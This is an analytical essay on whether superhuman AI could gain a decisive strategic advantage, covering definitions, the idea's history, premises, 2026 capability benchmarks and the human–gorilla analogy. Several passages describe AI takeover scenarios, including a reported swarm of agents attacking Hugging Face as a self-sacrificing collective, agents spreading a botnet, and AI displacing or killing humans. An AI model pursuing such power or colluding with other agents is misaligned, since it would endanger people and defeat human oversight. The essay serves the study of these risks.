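# Would Superhuman Intelligence Confer a Decisive Strategic Advantage?

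## What a decisive strategic advantage is and where the idea comes from

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over everyone else so large that its holder could take control of the world. The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes it as "a level of technological and other advantages" high enough for a project "to achieve complete world domination". Bostrom was writing about AI projects, and the term is still used mainly about AI. Many arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe assume that a sufficiently intelligent system, or a large number of such systems, could overpower the rest of the world.

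People who draw opposite conclusions about AI share this assumption. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert statements into three camps. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first actor to build a superintelligence to gain the means of easily disarming every opponent. Adherents of the extinction doctrine expect AI of about the same power but think humanity will lose control of it. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over human tasks without upending geopolitics, so that nobody gets the chance to prevail over everybody else. The first two camps disagree about who would hold the advantage, but both more or less take its existence for granted.

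Bostrom's definition describes an ability, which an actor can have whatever it wants and whether or not it acts. The ability also depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today, and that domination may require safety from future attacks as well as present ones. Bostrom's phrase "and other advantages" could include money, territory, secrecy or loyal followers, so a well-placed actor could in principle need only a modest technical lead.

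### Basic terms

Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually all domains of interest (a phrase repeated in Rafizadeh, *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*). A chess program that no human can beat does not qualify, because it only plays chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less demanding standard. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes it as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people.

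Bostrom left open how much "greatly" means, and current usage varies. A petition from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, the MIT professor Max Tegmark gave the far stronger example of an AI, or a "massive cluster of AIs", smarter than all eight billion people together. The difference matters for domination because an AI could meet the petition's definition by outthinking each person individually, yet still be unable to overpower the world's governments, armies and companies, which pool the thinking of millions.

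Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Writers call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes, but the meanings of these labels have changed. In 2014, Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* uses "slow" for a takeoff of months to years, which Bostrom had called moderate. So a "slow takeoff" in recent writing can still be very quick by government standards.

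An intelligence explosion is a takeoff driven by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do better research. Rendall and colleagues note that this loop can run through software, the quality of specialised chips, and the capacity to make those chips at scale. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) wrote that recursive self-improvement is "starting to happen" across the industry and that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026. Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer, so he has both inside knowledge and a commercial stake in the matter.

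An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI systems. It limits how many copies of an agent can work at once and how fast they think, roughly as food and working hours limit what a human population can do.

A decisive strategic advantage could lead to a singleton, a term Bostrom (2005) introduced in *What is a Singleton?* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. He listed among its powers preventing any internal or external threat to its own supremacy and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain. A world government or a lone AI could be a singleton. The holder of a decisive advantage would form a singleton if it used the advantage and kept what it won, but it may decline to act. A singleton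 could also form without a decisive advantage, since nations of equal strength might merge by agreement.

### Neighbouring ideas

Writers on AI and security often use the term "decisive military advantage" instead. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use it for the edge that a state with superintelligence would have over states without it, and they give two conditions. The leap in capability must be extremely rapid or discontinuous, since rivals could otherwise build their own systems and keep rough parity, or interfere with the project before it matured. It must also undermine existing deterrents, above all nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would meet these conditions, as advocates of an American race believe, and argue that racing would be dangerous if those advocates are right. Their paper is therefore not evidence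 that superintelligence would confer such an advantage.

An actor can have a military advantage without having a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. For example, an army that defeats every other army may still be unable to govern the countries it has beaten. It also seems possible, at least in theory, for an actor to become dominant through ownership, persuasion or control of infrastructure without fighting a battle.

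Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, treats phrases from two prominent advocates of an American lead as equivalent to Bostrom's term. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes of "decisive economic and military advantage", and Amodei, in a 2024 essay, of "robust military superiority". Amodei's phrase, though still a large claim about AI, seems to describe less than world domination. He hoped that such superiority might lead to an "eternal 1991", and in 1991 the United States had no military equal but did not control the world. Russia kept its nuclear arsenal, and China kept its government.

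*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) uses the term "strategic monopoly" instead. Amadori and colleagues quote its view that a state with such a monopoly "could reshape world affairs on its own terms", and its comparison of sole possession of superintelligence to the position of the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But being the only state with a technology does not guarantee a decisive advantage, which depends on what the state can do with it. The United States alone had nuclear weapons until 1949 and did not rule the world, so the claim that a monopoly on superintelligence would confer a decisive advantage needs its own argument.

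Being much stronger than everyone else is also not enough for a decisive advantage. Mateusz calls a state's advantage non-decisive if the state would win a war against all its rivals but suffer sizable losses, or if it could bargain from strength but not dictate terms. He also gives the example of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants, at most a few hundred people with Stone Age tools, have met every attempt at contact with violence. Despite the enormous technological gap, no modern state has imposed its will on them by morally acceptable means. The example is weaker than it seems, because Mateusz himself allows that outsiders have little to gain on the island, and a state indifferent to the islanders' lives could overrun it at once. It still shows that whether an advantage is decisive depends on what an actor is willing to do and to lose, and an AI system might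 not share the scruples that protect the Sentinelese.

A point of no return, by contrast, is the moment after which people can no longer change where events are heading. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* used the phrase in November 2026 to paraphrase a warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that people could lose control to increasingly powerful machines. Humanity could pass such a point without anyone holding a decisive advantage, for instance by handing over so many functions to AI systems that it could no longer take them back. It could also do so years before any AI system was strong enough to win an open conflict.

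The most important distinction is between the power to rule and the power to destroy. The AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala argued in a 2018 chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, that an AI system could cause a catastrophe with less than a decisive strategic advantage. An AI system that wrecked human civilisation and perished in its own attack would not have achieved dominance, but the outcome would be as bad as any. Sotala therefore uses a lower threshold, the major strategic advantage, which is enough of an advantage to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He takes "catastrophic" to mean serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million deaths or more.

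Some current fears fall below even that threshold. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be an unprecedented disaster, but it would leave every government in place. Sotala's objection is sound. Even if no AI could ever win a decisive advantage, AI could still kill a great many people, so a finding about decisive advantages can't settle how dangerous AI is.

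### Four test cases

An actor might be able to destroy everyone, including itself, for example with an engineered pathogen to which nobody is immune. This would not give it a decisive strategic advantage under Bostrom's definition, because it would not survive to dominate anyone. The case is less clear if the actor threatens to use the weapon unless others obey. The threat works only if the victims believe the actor would rather die than be disobeyed, and it no longer gives the actor a special position once a second actor has the same weapon. The actor is also open to attack whenever the victims find a way to disarm it.

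Small changes to the case reverse the conclusion. Pimpale imagines a bioweapon that kills 99 per cent of humanity and spares a select few who are immune. A terrorist group among them could well become dominant. LessWrong's *Singleton* notes that a singleton need not support a civilisation and may obliterate it on coming to power. An AI system that killed every human and kept running would satisfy the definition, provided it could maintain its own machines afterwards.

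Bostrom and Pimpale disagree about whether an actor that could win but never would has a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom separated the advantage from the willingness to use it, so by his definition a pacifist superpower with an invincible weapon has one. Pimpale argues that a pathway an agent would never use, even in retaliation, can hardly count. Pimpale's working definition therefore requires an actor to have both the unilateral ability and the "plausible political will" to stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own, and to be able to continue its own development meanwhile. Under this definition, the same weapon can give a decisive advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy unwilling to use it.

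Pimpale's definition is useful for predicting what a particular government will do, but Bostrom's is better for judging the risk from AI. The will to use an advantage can change overnight through an election, a coup or a theft, while the ability remains and passes to whoever takes control. Rivals also cannot inspect one another's intentions, and Katzke and Futerman argue that a nuclear-armed state would rationally treat an adversary's superintelligence project as a threat to its existence. What AI systems want is contested enough to need separate treatment, which is impossible if the definition of what they can do already includes it.

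Pimpale also replaces world domination in the definition with a freeze on rivals' technology, arguing that an actor who alone keeps advancing will eventually dominate. That forecast could be wrong. A rival with frozen technology and a few hundred working nuclear missiles can still refuse many orders. Whether the actor has an advantage now or only good prospects then depends on how long domination would take.

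Pimpale also gives the example of a treaty bloc. A group of countries sets up a joint project, a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory, and backs it with strong punishments for any country that defects. Pimpale says that the collective leadership of the project's leading countries would then have a decisive strategic advantage, without any fighting. Whether this is right depends on how far the bloc acts as one. According to the EA Forum's entry on singletons, humanity has to behave roughly like a coherent agent to constitute a singleton, and the same test works for a smaller group. A bloc that can make a decision, carry it out and punish its own members qualifies as a holder of the advantage. If each member keeps a veto and its own AI programme, the bloc has large combined resources but cannot direct them as a single agent, and its advantage lasts only as long as no member leaves.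 If every country joins, the bloc becomes a singleton and there are no outsiders left to have an advantage over.

The last case is a group of AI systems that could prevail together though none could alone. Bostrom's definition requires a single holder, but a group of systems can count as one if it passes the test of coherence. Copies of a single model that share an aim might pass it easily. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, an incident that alarmed Amodei. He describes them as having acted like a "fanatically devoted collective", with agents sacrificing themselves for the success of the group.

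Systems with different makers and different aims might together displace people from every position of influence, through open conflict or simply by doing each job better, and then go on competing with one another. Humanity would have lost, but no one would ever have had a decisive strategic advantage in the strict sense. Amadori and colleagues include a gradual surrender of control of this kind among the routes that adherents of the extinction doctrine fear. Anyone who asks whether AI could overpower humanity still has to consider this possibility, because it does not require any single system to pull ahead of the others.

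### Where the idea comes from

The idea rests on an argument that the British mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can, as CBS News quotes him, "surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever", and reasoned that such a machine could design even better machines, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good said little about rivals or conquest. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the idea more urgent in a 1993 essay on what he called the Singularity, a time beyond which human affairs as we know them would end. He also argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that banning it would only ensure that someone else got it first.

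Whether one project could leave all others behind became a separate question in 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, debated the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI could improve itself so quickly that even one built by a small team might overtake the world. Hanson answered that earlier accelerations, such as farming and industry, had come from many innovations by many people, and that AI firms would likewise trade with and copy from one another. Much of the later argument restates one of these two positions.

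Bostrom's 2014 book introduced the terms used in this debate. He argued that the outcome depends on how fast the takeoff is and how far the leading project is ahead of the next, and he treated whether the leader would use its position as a separate question. Pimpale notes that many people thinking about the subject at the time expected an AI built from explicitly programmed logic and search, which could revise itself within hours. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, need lengthy training, which makes a slower takeoff with several projects at a similar level more likely.

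By 2018, Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, had made the slower picture more specific. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. On this view, somewhat weaker AI will already have transformed the world by the time the most powerful AI arrives, so the leader's opponents will have systems nearly as good as its own. Christiano did not find this reassuring, and in 2019 he described how humanity might lose control to many AI systems at once.

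Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) shifted the argument from machines gaining a decisive advantage to states gaining one. The *Summary of Situational Awareness* gives his timetable as AGI by about 2027 and vastly superhuman AI roughly a year later, followed by a decisive military advantage. In a rapid intelligence explosion, he wrote, a lead of "mere months could be decisive". The argument quickly reached Washington. Later that year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in effect replied in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they agreed that the AI would be that powerful but argued that the AI itself would hold the power, whichever state built it.

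By 2026 politicians and executives were using the idea as a premise for policy, often without naming it. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Amodei's September essay uses the same assumption to argue that developers should slow down, because recursive self-improvement could outrun anyone's ability to control the result. But he also uses it to argue that democracies can slow only by as much as they lead, since Chinese projects that pulled ahead would "be in a position to militarily dominate democracies (for example with AI-driven drones)". The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and repeated that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

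Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objected that the step from a lead to domination is "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it is and how long it lasts, and points out that drones also require minerals, factories, energy and trained units. He accepts that China could gain a serious advantage from, for example, cyberattacks that American systems could neither detect nor counter, but he attributes that advantage to the specific gap in capability rather than to a higher place on a leaderboard. The objection is sound, because the sentence about drones doesn't explain how one side would get enough of them or why the other side couldn't shoot them down. Commercial motives make this omission harder to excuse. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies have promoted the story of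 a race with China while seeking military contracts and lighter regulation. The story may still be true, but its popularity is poor evidence for it when companies have these motives to promote it.

RAND, an American policy research institute, is more cautious. According to *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), RAND advises the United States to preserve its "Freedom of Action" because nobody yet knows what the path to superintelligence will look like.

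### The five premises

Between "AI will become very intelligent" and "AI could take over the world" lie several separate claims, and the critics mentioned so far are mostly attacking different ones. Set out in order, they are:

1. Intellects far beyond the human are possible. This would be false if human thinking were already close to some ceiling, or if more intelligence brought only slight improvements in the tasks that matter.
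2. Intelligence converts into power. A mind can be brilliant and have no money, no allies and no one who does what it asks.
3. Physical and predictive limits do not block the conversion. Pimpale reports the criticism that a "wonderweapon" may need large amounts of energy, experiments and other slow and costly inputs, which no quantity of thought replaces. Some systems may also be impossible to forecast far ahead, however clever the forecaster.
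4. The gain would outrun every rival. Hanson and Christiano doubted this one, and so do those who expect secrets to leak or competitors to sabotage the leader.
5. The holder could use the power and keep it. A victim might retaliate, a conquered population might prove ungovernable, or the winning side might fall apart.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. For example, several superintelligent systems controlled by different parties might transform medicine but keep one another in check, in which case only the fourth premise would fail. Or an AI might be far better than every rival at design, but the factories its designs require could still take years to build.

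The five premises are not independent, though, so multiplying their separate probabilities would be a mistake. A very fast intelligence explosion, for example, would make both the first and the fourth more likely. Some premises would also be more reassuring to find false than others. If the second is false, superintelligence is a research tool and the danger comes mostly from its users. If only the fifth is false, the attempt at domination may still kill millions of people before it fails.

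## Three ways an intellect can exceed the human one

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not specify how an intellect exceeds the human one, but in chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* he distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and, as Pablo and Leo write in *Quality superintelligence*, "qualitatively much more intelligent".

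Speed, collective and quality superintelligence suit different kinds of work. If every step of a proof depends on the one before, extra colleagues would hardly help, but a mind running at 100 times human speed would get through ten years of reasoning in about five weeks. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 5*, a collective does best on work that its members can divide up and do in parallel, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. Searching millions of lines of code for security flaws is one example of such work. A quality superintelligence could do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all. Examples are hard to give, because describing the work in detail would take much of the ability needed to do it, but a rough analogy is that a hundred people who can't follow algebra couldn't do a mathematician's work by pooling their efforts.

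The line between speed and quality is open to dispute, because a person with enough paper and patience can carry out the steps of any computer program by hand. A fast enough person could therefore compute anything a quality superintelligence computes. This equivalence is not very useful in practice. A large language model may perform a trillion arithmetic operations to produce one word, which would take a person about 30,000 years at one operation a second. That person would also be following the program without understanding it, and somebody else would have had to write it.

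Bostrom argued that each form could in time develop the technology to create the other two. A collective could have some members work on faster chips and others on better designs for minds, and a quality superintelligence could presumably do both. The step from speed to quality is doubtful, because a fast mind of human quality can build a better kind of mind only if human-quality thinking is enough to discover how. The record of AI research so far suggests that it is, since people have repeatedly improved AI systems without becoming smarter themselves.

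### What speed buys

A mind running at 100 times human speed does a century of thinking in a calendar year. A ten-minute wait feels like about 17 hours, and a week-long experiment feels like nearly two years. *Superintelligence 5* adds that such a mind could partly cope with the slowness of the outside world by being very small or by working in a virtual environment. Still, if a tenth of the time humans need for a project is spent waiting for the physical world, a mind 100 times faster would finish it only about nine times as fast.

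Another objection is that a faster mind of the same quality may just make the same mistakes faster. Isaac Newton spent decades on alchemy, and if he had thought a hundred times faster, he would probably have done a hundred times as much of it. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter accordingly treated a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion separately.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found some evidence for the objection using a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six AI models each started from an already highly optimised entry and could spend up to $10,000 per run on improving it. People spend roughly $2,500 for each one per cent of extra speed, though METR calls this figure very uncertain. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and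 Opus 4.8, gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent, and no model remained better value than people above a budget of $3,300. Larger budgets gave the models more attempts but apparently not better ideas, though newer models might do better.

Still, extra thinking does help a fixed mind to some extent. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in one test set-up, the model scored 38.6 per cent at medium reasoning effort, 54.8 at high, 59.3 at the next setting and 62.7 at the maximum. Most of the gain came from the step from medium to high. Speed seems most valuable where a thinker can tell that an attempt has failed and try something else, as in a game or a proof, and much less valuable where nothing reveals the mistake.

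### Room above the human level

The argument that intelligence could go well beyond the human level starts with the brain's physical limits. A brain has to fit inside a skull that can pass through a birth canal, and it runs on about 20 watts. A data centre has neither constraint. Nerve signals travel at about 120 metres per second and neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, according to Shortform's summary of Bostrom's book. Electronic signals can travel at close to the speed of light, and ordinary processors cycle billions of times a second. People can also hold only a handful of items in working memory, while a computer can hold an entire codebase in memory.

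I think human evolution is also evidence against a ceiling on intelligence exactly at the human level, which would be a strange coincidence. Natural selection modified an ape's brain for survival and reproduction in small bands, not for physics. People built a technological civilisation very soon, in evolutionary terms, after they became able to. Bostrom inferred that humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have built one.

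Most of these facts concern hardware, though, and they show more room for improvement in speed and size than in quality. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that the biggest problem with Bostrom's argument is how little he says about what intelligence is. The criticism is fair, because without an account of intelligence nobody can work out how much insight a bigger or faster brain would gain. The best physical argument for an improvement in quality concerns working memory, since a mind can only connect ideas that it can hold at the same time.

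In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the hypothesis's defenders have not supported the growth assumptions behind their claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. Doubling the number of transistors on computer chips at a steady rate took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. If intelligence behaves similarly, each improvement in AI will take more work than the last, and the improved AI may not be capable enough to do the extra work.

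Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out a model, adapted from growth economics, that makes the disagreement more exact:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

Here A is the efficiency with which AI systems turn compute into research, C is the amount of compute, and δ is a constant for research productivity. The number λ is at most 1, and is lower when parallel researchers duplicate more of one another's work. The number β is higher when ideas become harder to find more quickly. With compute held fixed, A grows exponentially if λ equals β, faster than exponentially if λ is larger, and more slowly if β is larger. Thorstad's point about ideas amounts to claiming that β is large.

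Ord notes that A measures efficiency, so even in the explosive case the model describes rapid growth in labour, not in intelligence. In Bostrom's terms, this would produce a speed or collective superintelligence, which might or might not then develop the better kind of thinking that he calls quality superintelligence.

Ord also doubts that growth could become infinite, even in theory, because of the generation time, which is how long one trip round the feedback loop takes. In a 1985 toy model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, computing speed doubles after two years, the faster machines achieve the next doubling in one year, the next takes six months, and speed becomes infinite at the end of year four. This requires the generation time to shrink towards zero, but training a model or building a chip factory takes some minimum time. If the generation time has a minimum and each loop brings the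 same percentage gain, growth would speed up, settle into a fast exponential and eventually level off.

No one knows where AI's abilities would level off. Ord lists possible ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks, training data and the AI that starts the process. The physical limits seem to be far above what any brain can do. Poor data or an unsuitable starting design could more plausibly stop AI near the human level, at least for a while, but researchers could then look for other data and designs.

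Whether returns are diminishing also depends on how progress is measured. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Elo measures playing strength, and the difference between two ratings gives the expected score. The same caution applies to a recent estimate by METR, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate. That is evidence against an early stall, but Anthropic redacted the most important data, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

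The case for minds much faster and more numerous than human ones is strong, while the case for much better ones is good but less direct. Thorstad's objections apply mainly to a quick ascent, so they weaken the claim that one project would outpace its rivals more than the claim that superintelligence is possible.

### AI systems in late 2026

Today's systems are already faster than people at many simple tasks. Developers can also run many copies at once, although how well the copies work together is a separate question. It is harder to judge how the quality of these systems' thinking compares with that of people.

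Mathematics provides the best evidence for superior quality of thought. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem about networks. In November 2026 the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A newsletter is weak support for such a major claim, and mathematicians would also need to confirm that the formal statement matches the real problem. Even if the proof stands, quality may not be the only advantage it shows, because it originally ran to 17.4 million lines, which would take a person writing 1,000 lines a day about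 48 years. Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

ARC-AGI-3 tests a more ordinary skill, working out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game. Each level is scored against the second-best of ten first-time human players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. A system that needs ten times as many actions as that player gets 1 per cent for the level. Every leading model scored below 1 per cent at the launch in March 2026. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the software that connected it to the test (the harness).

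ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model selects. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown a similar gap in July, scoring 7.8 per cent in the official harness and 38.3 per cent in OpenAI's own, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general-purpose settings of this kind as fair if developers report them clearly. Much of what looked like weak reasoning was therefore due to poor memory, which is easier to fix.

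The scale gives no credit for beating the human baseline, so a score near 100 per cent does not show that Astra is superhuman. Better evidence is that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 per cent of levels. But people find these games manageable, and high scores may partly reflect training on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that, on a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way.

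METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, at which the agent would succeed half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (2023), 40 minutes for o1 (2024) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The last estimate has a wide range, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite took people eight hours or more, according to METR (2026).

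The scale is also uneven. The statistician William Fithian reanalysed the data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The rise from GPT-4 to o1 was almost entirely within the 2-to-30-minute range, so it was less impressive than it looked. This objection applies less to the later rise to 12 hours, which extends far beyond that range.

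An AI that can complete long, tidy tasks may not manage equally long tasks at work. A computer can score METR's tasks, and few of them penalise mistakes or require dealing with other people, as Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph*. OpenAI's internal figures suggest that these differences matter a good deal. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 had already completed about half of METR's 12-hour tasks. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ.

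In a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Ord points out that even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the benchmark. A system could reach it and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

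Because of this unevenness, a system should be called "superhuman" only with respect to a particular domain. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Bostrom's standard of "virtually all domains" is therefore still some way off, but an AI could be dangerous without meeting it.

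The pattern of strengths reflects how developers train AI systems. They have made much of their recent progress through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, on tasks where a computer can check the answer. A computer can check whether an attacker has broken into a network, but it can't check a judgment about whether a general will change sides, and nobody can rerun that situation thousands of times to find out. If current methods continue, AI systems will probably become superhuman at hacking well before they become superhuman at politics.

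## Human dominance over other animals and its causes

The best-known argument that intelligence converts into power is a comparison with gorillas. A gorilla is far stronger than a person, yet whether gorillas survive depends mostly on what people do about forests, hunting and national parks. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that humanity would be in the gorillas' position if machines came to surpass human brains in general intelligence. The argument has four steps:

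1. Humans control what happens to gorillas, and gorillas have no comparable control over humans.
2. Humans have this control because their brains can do things that gorilla brains can't.
3. A superintelligence would surpass human brains in much the same way.
4. A superintelligence would therefore control what happens to humans.

Hardly anyone disputes that humans control the fate of gorillas. The claim that this is due to human brains is more doubtful, because people also have things that no single brain produced, such as writing, farms and armies. The conclusion could also fail if humans would be better placed against an AI than gorillas are against humans. The argument also generalises from a single case. The psychologist Steven Pinker points out in *The cognitive niche* (2010) that *Homo sapiens* is too unusual for statistical tests of why it evolved as it did. The argument therefore depends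 on working out how humans came to dominate.

### The scale and timing of human dominance

Biomass is one measure of human dominance. A team led by Lior Greenspoon at the Weizmann Institute estimated in 2025 that the total mass of wild mammals, on land and at sea, had fallen from about 200 million tonnes in 1850 to about 60 million. Humans and their domesticated animals now weigh about 1.1 billion tonnes. The mass of humans alone rose from about 50 million to 420 million tonnes, according to Daily Maverick (2025). Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025) puts the wild share of all mammal mass at around half in 1850 and roughly 5 per cent in 2020.

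However, a species' total weight does not by itself show how much power it has. An earlier estimate by the same team, reported by Scientific American, put the world's cattle at 420 million tonnes and its people at 390 million, though cattle hold no such power. The figures are evidence of human power because people decided which animals would multiply.

Comparisons with the distant past are less reliable. In 2018 Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated that large land mammals, including humans, contain over four times as much carbon as they did before the prehistoric extinctions of large animals. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticizes journalists and campaigners for largely ignoring how uncertain the prehistoric figure is, although Bar-On's team warned about it.

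Human dominance also came late. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, according to *Environmental changes and the emergence of zoonoses*. About 11,000 years ago there were still only about 4 million people and about 300 million tonnes of vertebrates, according to *Circling the drain*. If those people averaged 50 kilograms each, they made up less than 0.1 per cent of vertebrate mass.

Small bands of hunters could apparently wipe out a species long before humans could manage whole landscapes. Pinker mentions the common view that prehistoric humans caused many extinctions of large animals wherever they first arrived. Our World in Data estimates that the mass of land mammals fell from about 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago to 90 million 10,000 years ago, though the changing climate may account for part of the decline.

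This delay is hard to explain by individual brainpower alone. For most of those 300,000 years, people had brains of about the modern size but lived as scattered foragers. Their population later grew from one billion to eight billion in about two centuries. Bostrom gave part of the credit to culture. He wrote that human brains let people accumulate information over generations, and that after people adopted farming, larger and denser populations had more ideas and spread them more easily.

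### Clever individuals or inherited knowledge

Pinker's explanation emphasises reasoning. Animals and plants evolve defences against whatever eats them, and their predators evolve ways round those defences, all over many generations. Humans can think of a way round in an afternoon, which gives them a great advantage because other species can respond only by evolving. Pinker calls this way of life the cognitive niche, a term he takes from the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore.

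He gives the example of Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon, who catch armadillos that live several feet underground. They recognise an active burrow by the insects at its entrance, fill it with smoke by burning the slow-burning crust of old termite nests, and seal any other exits the smoke reveals. On one hunt, they dug several holes and found nothing. One man then tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it. The others listened at the surface for the knot, dug where they heard it, and found the armadillo on their first attempt with this method.

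In *The cultural niche* (2011), Boyd, Richerson and Henrich accept that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and reasoning about causes, but they don't think this explains human success. They credit cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques that people build up over generations and that no individual could invent alone. Henrich later developed this argument in his book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015).

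Their best-known evidence comes from capable people who lacked local knowledge. In 1845 Sir John Franklin set out to find the North-West Passage with two ships, a large library and three years' food. Ice trapped the ships off King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and every man eventually died. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived there for almost a thousand years and knew how to sew waterproof boots, build snow houses, burn seal fat in stone lamps and harpoon seals at their breathing holes. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island in 1903–04, learned these skills from the Netsilik and survived.

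Franklin's expedition is an imperfect test of intelligence because even skilled hunters might have struggled to feed everyone. Over a hundred men, many of them ill, were trying to live where the Netsilik hunted in small groups.

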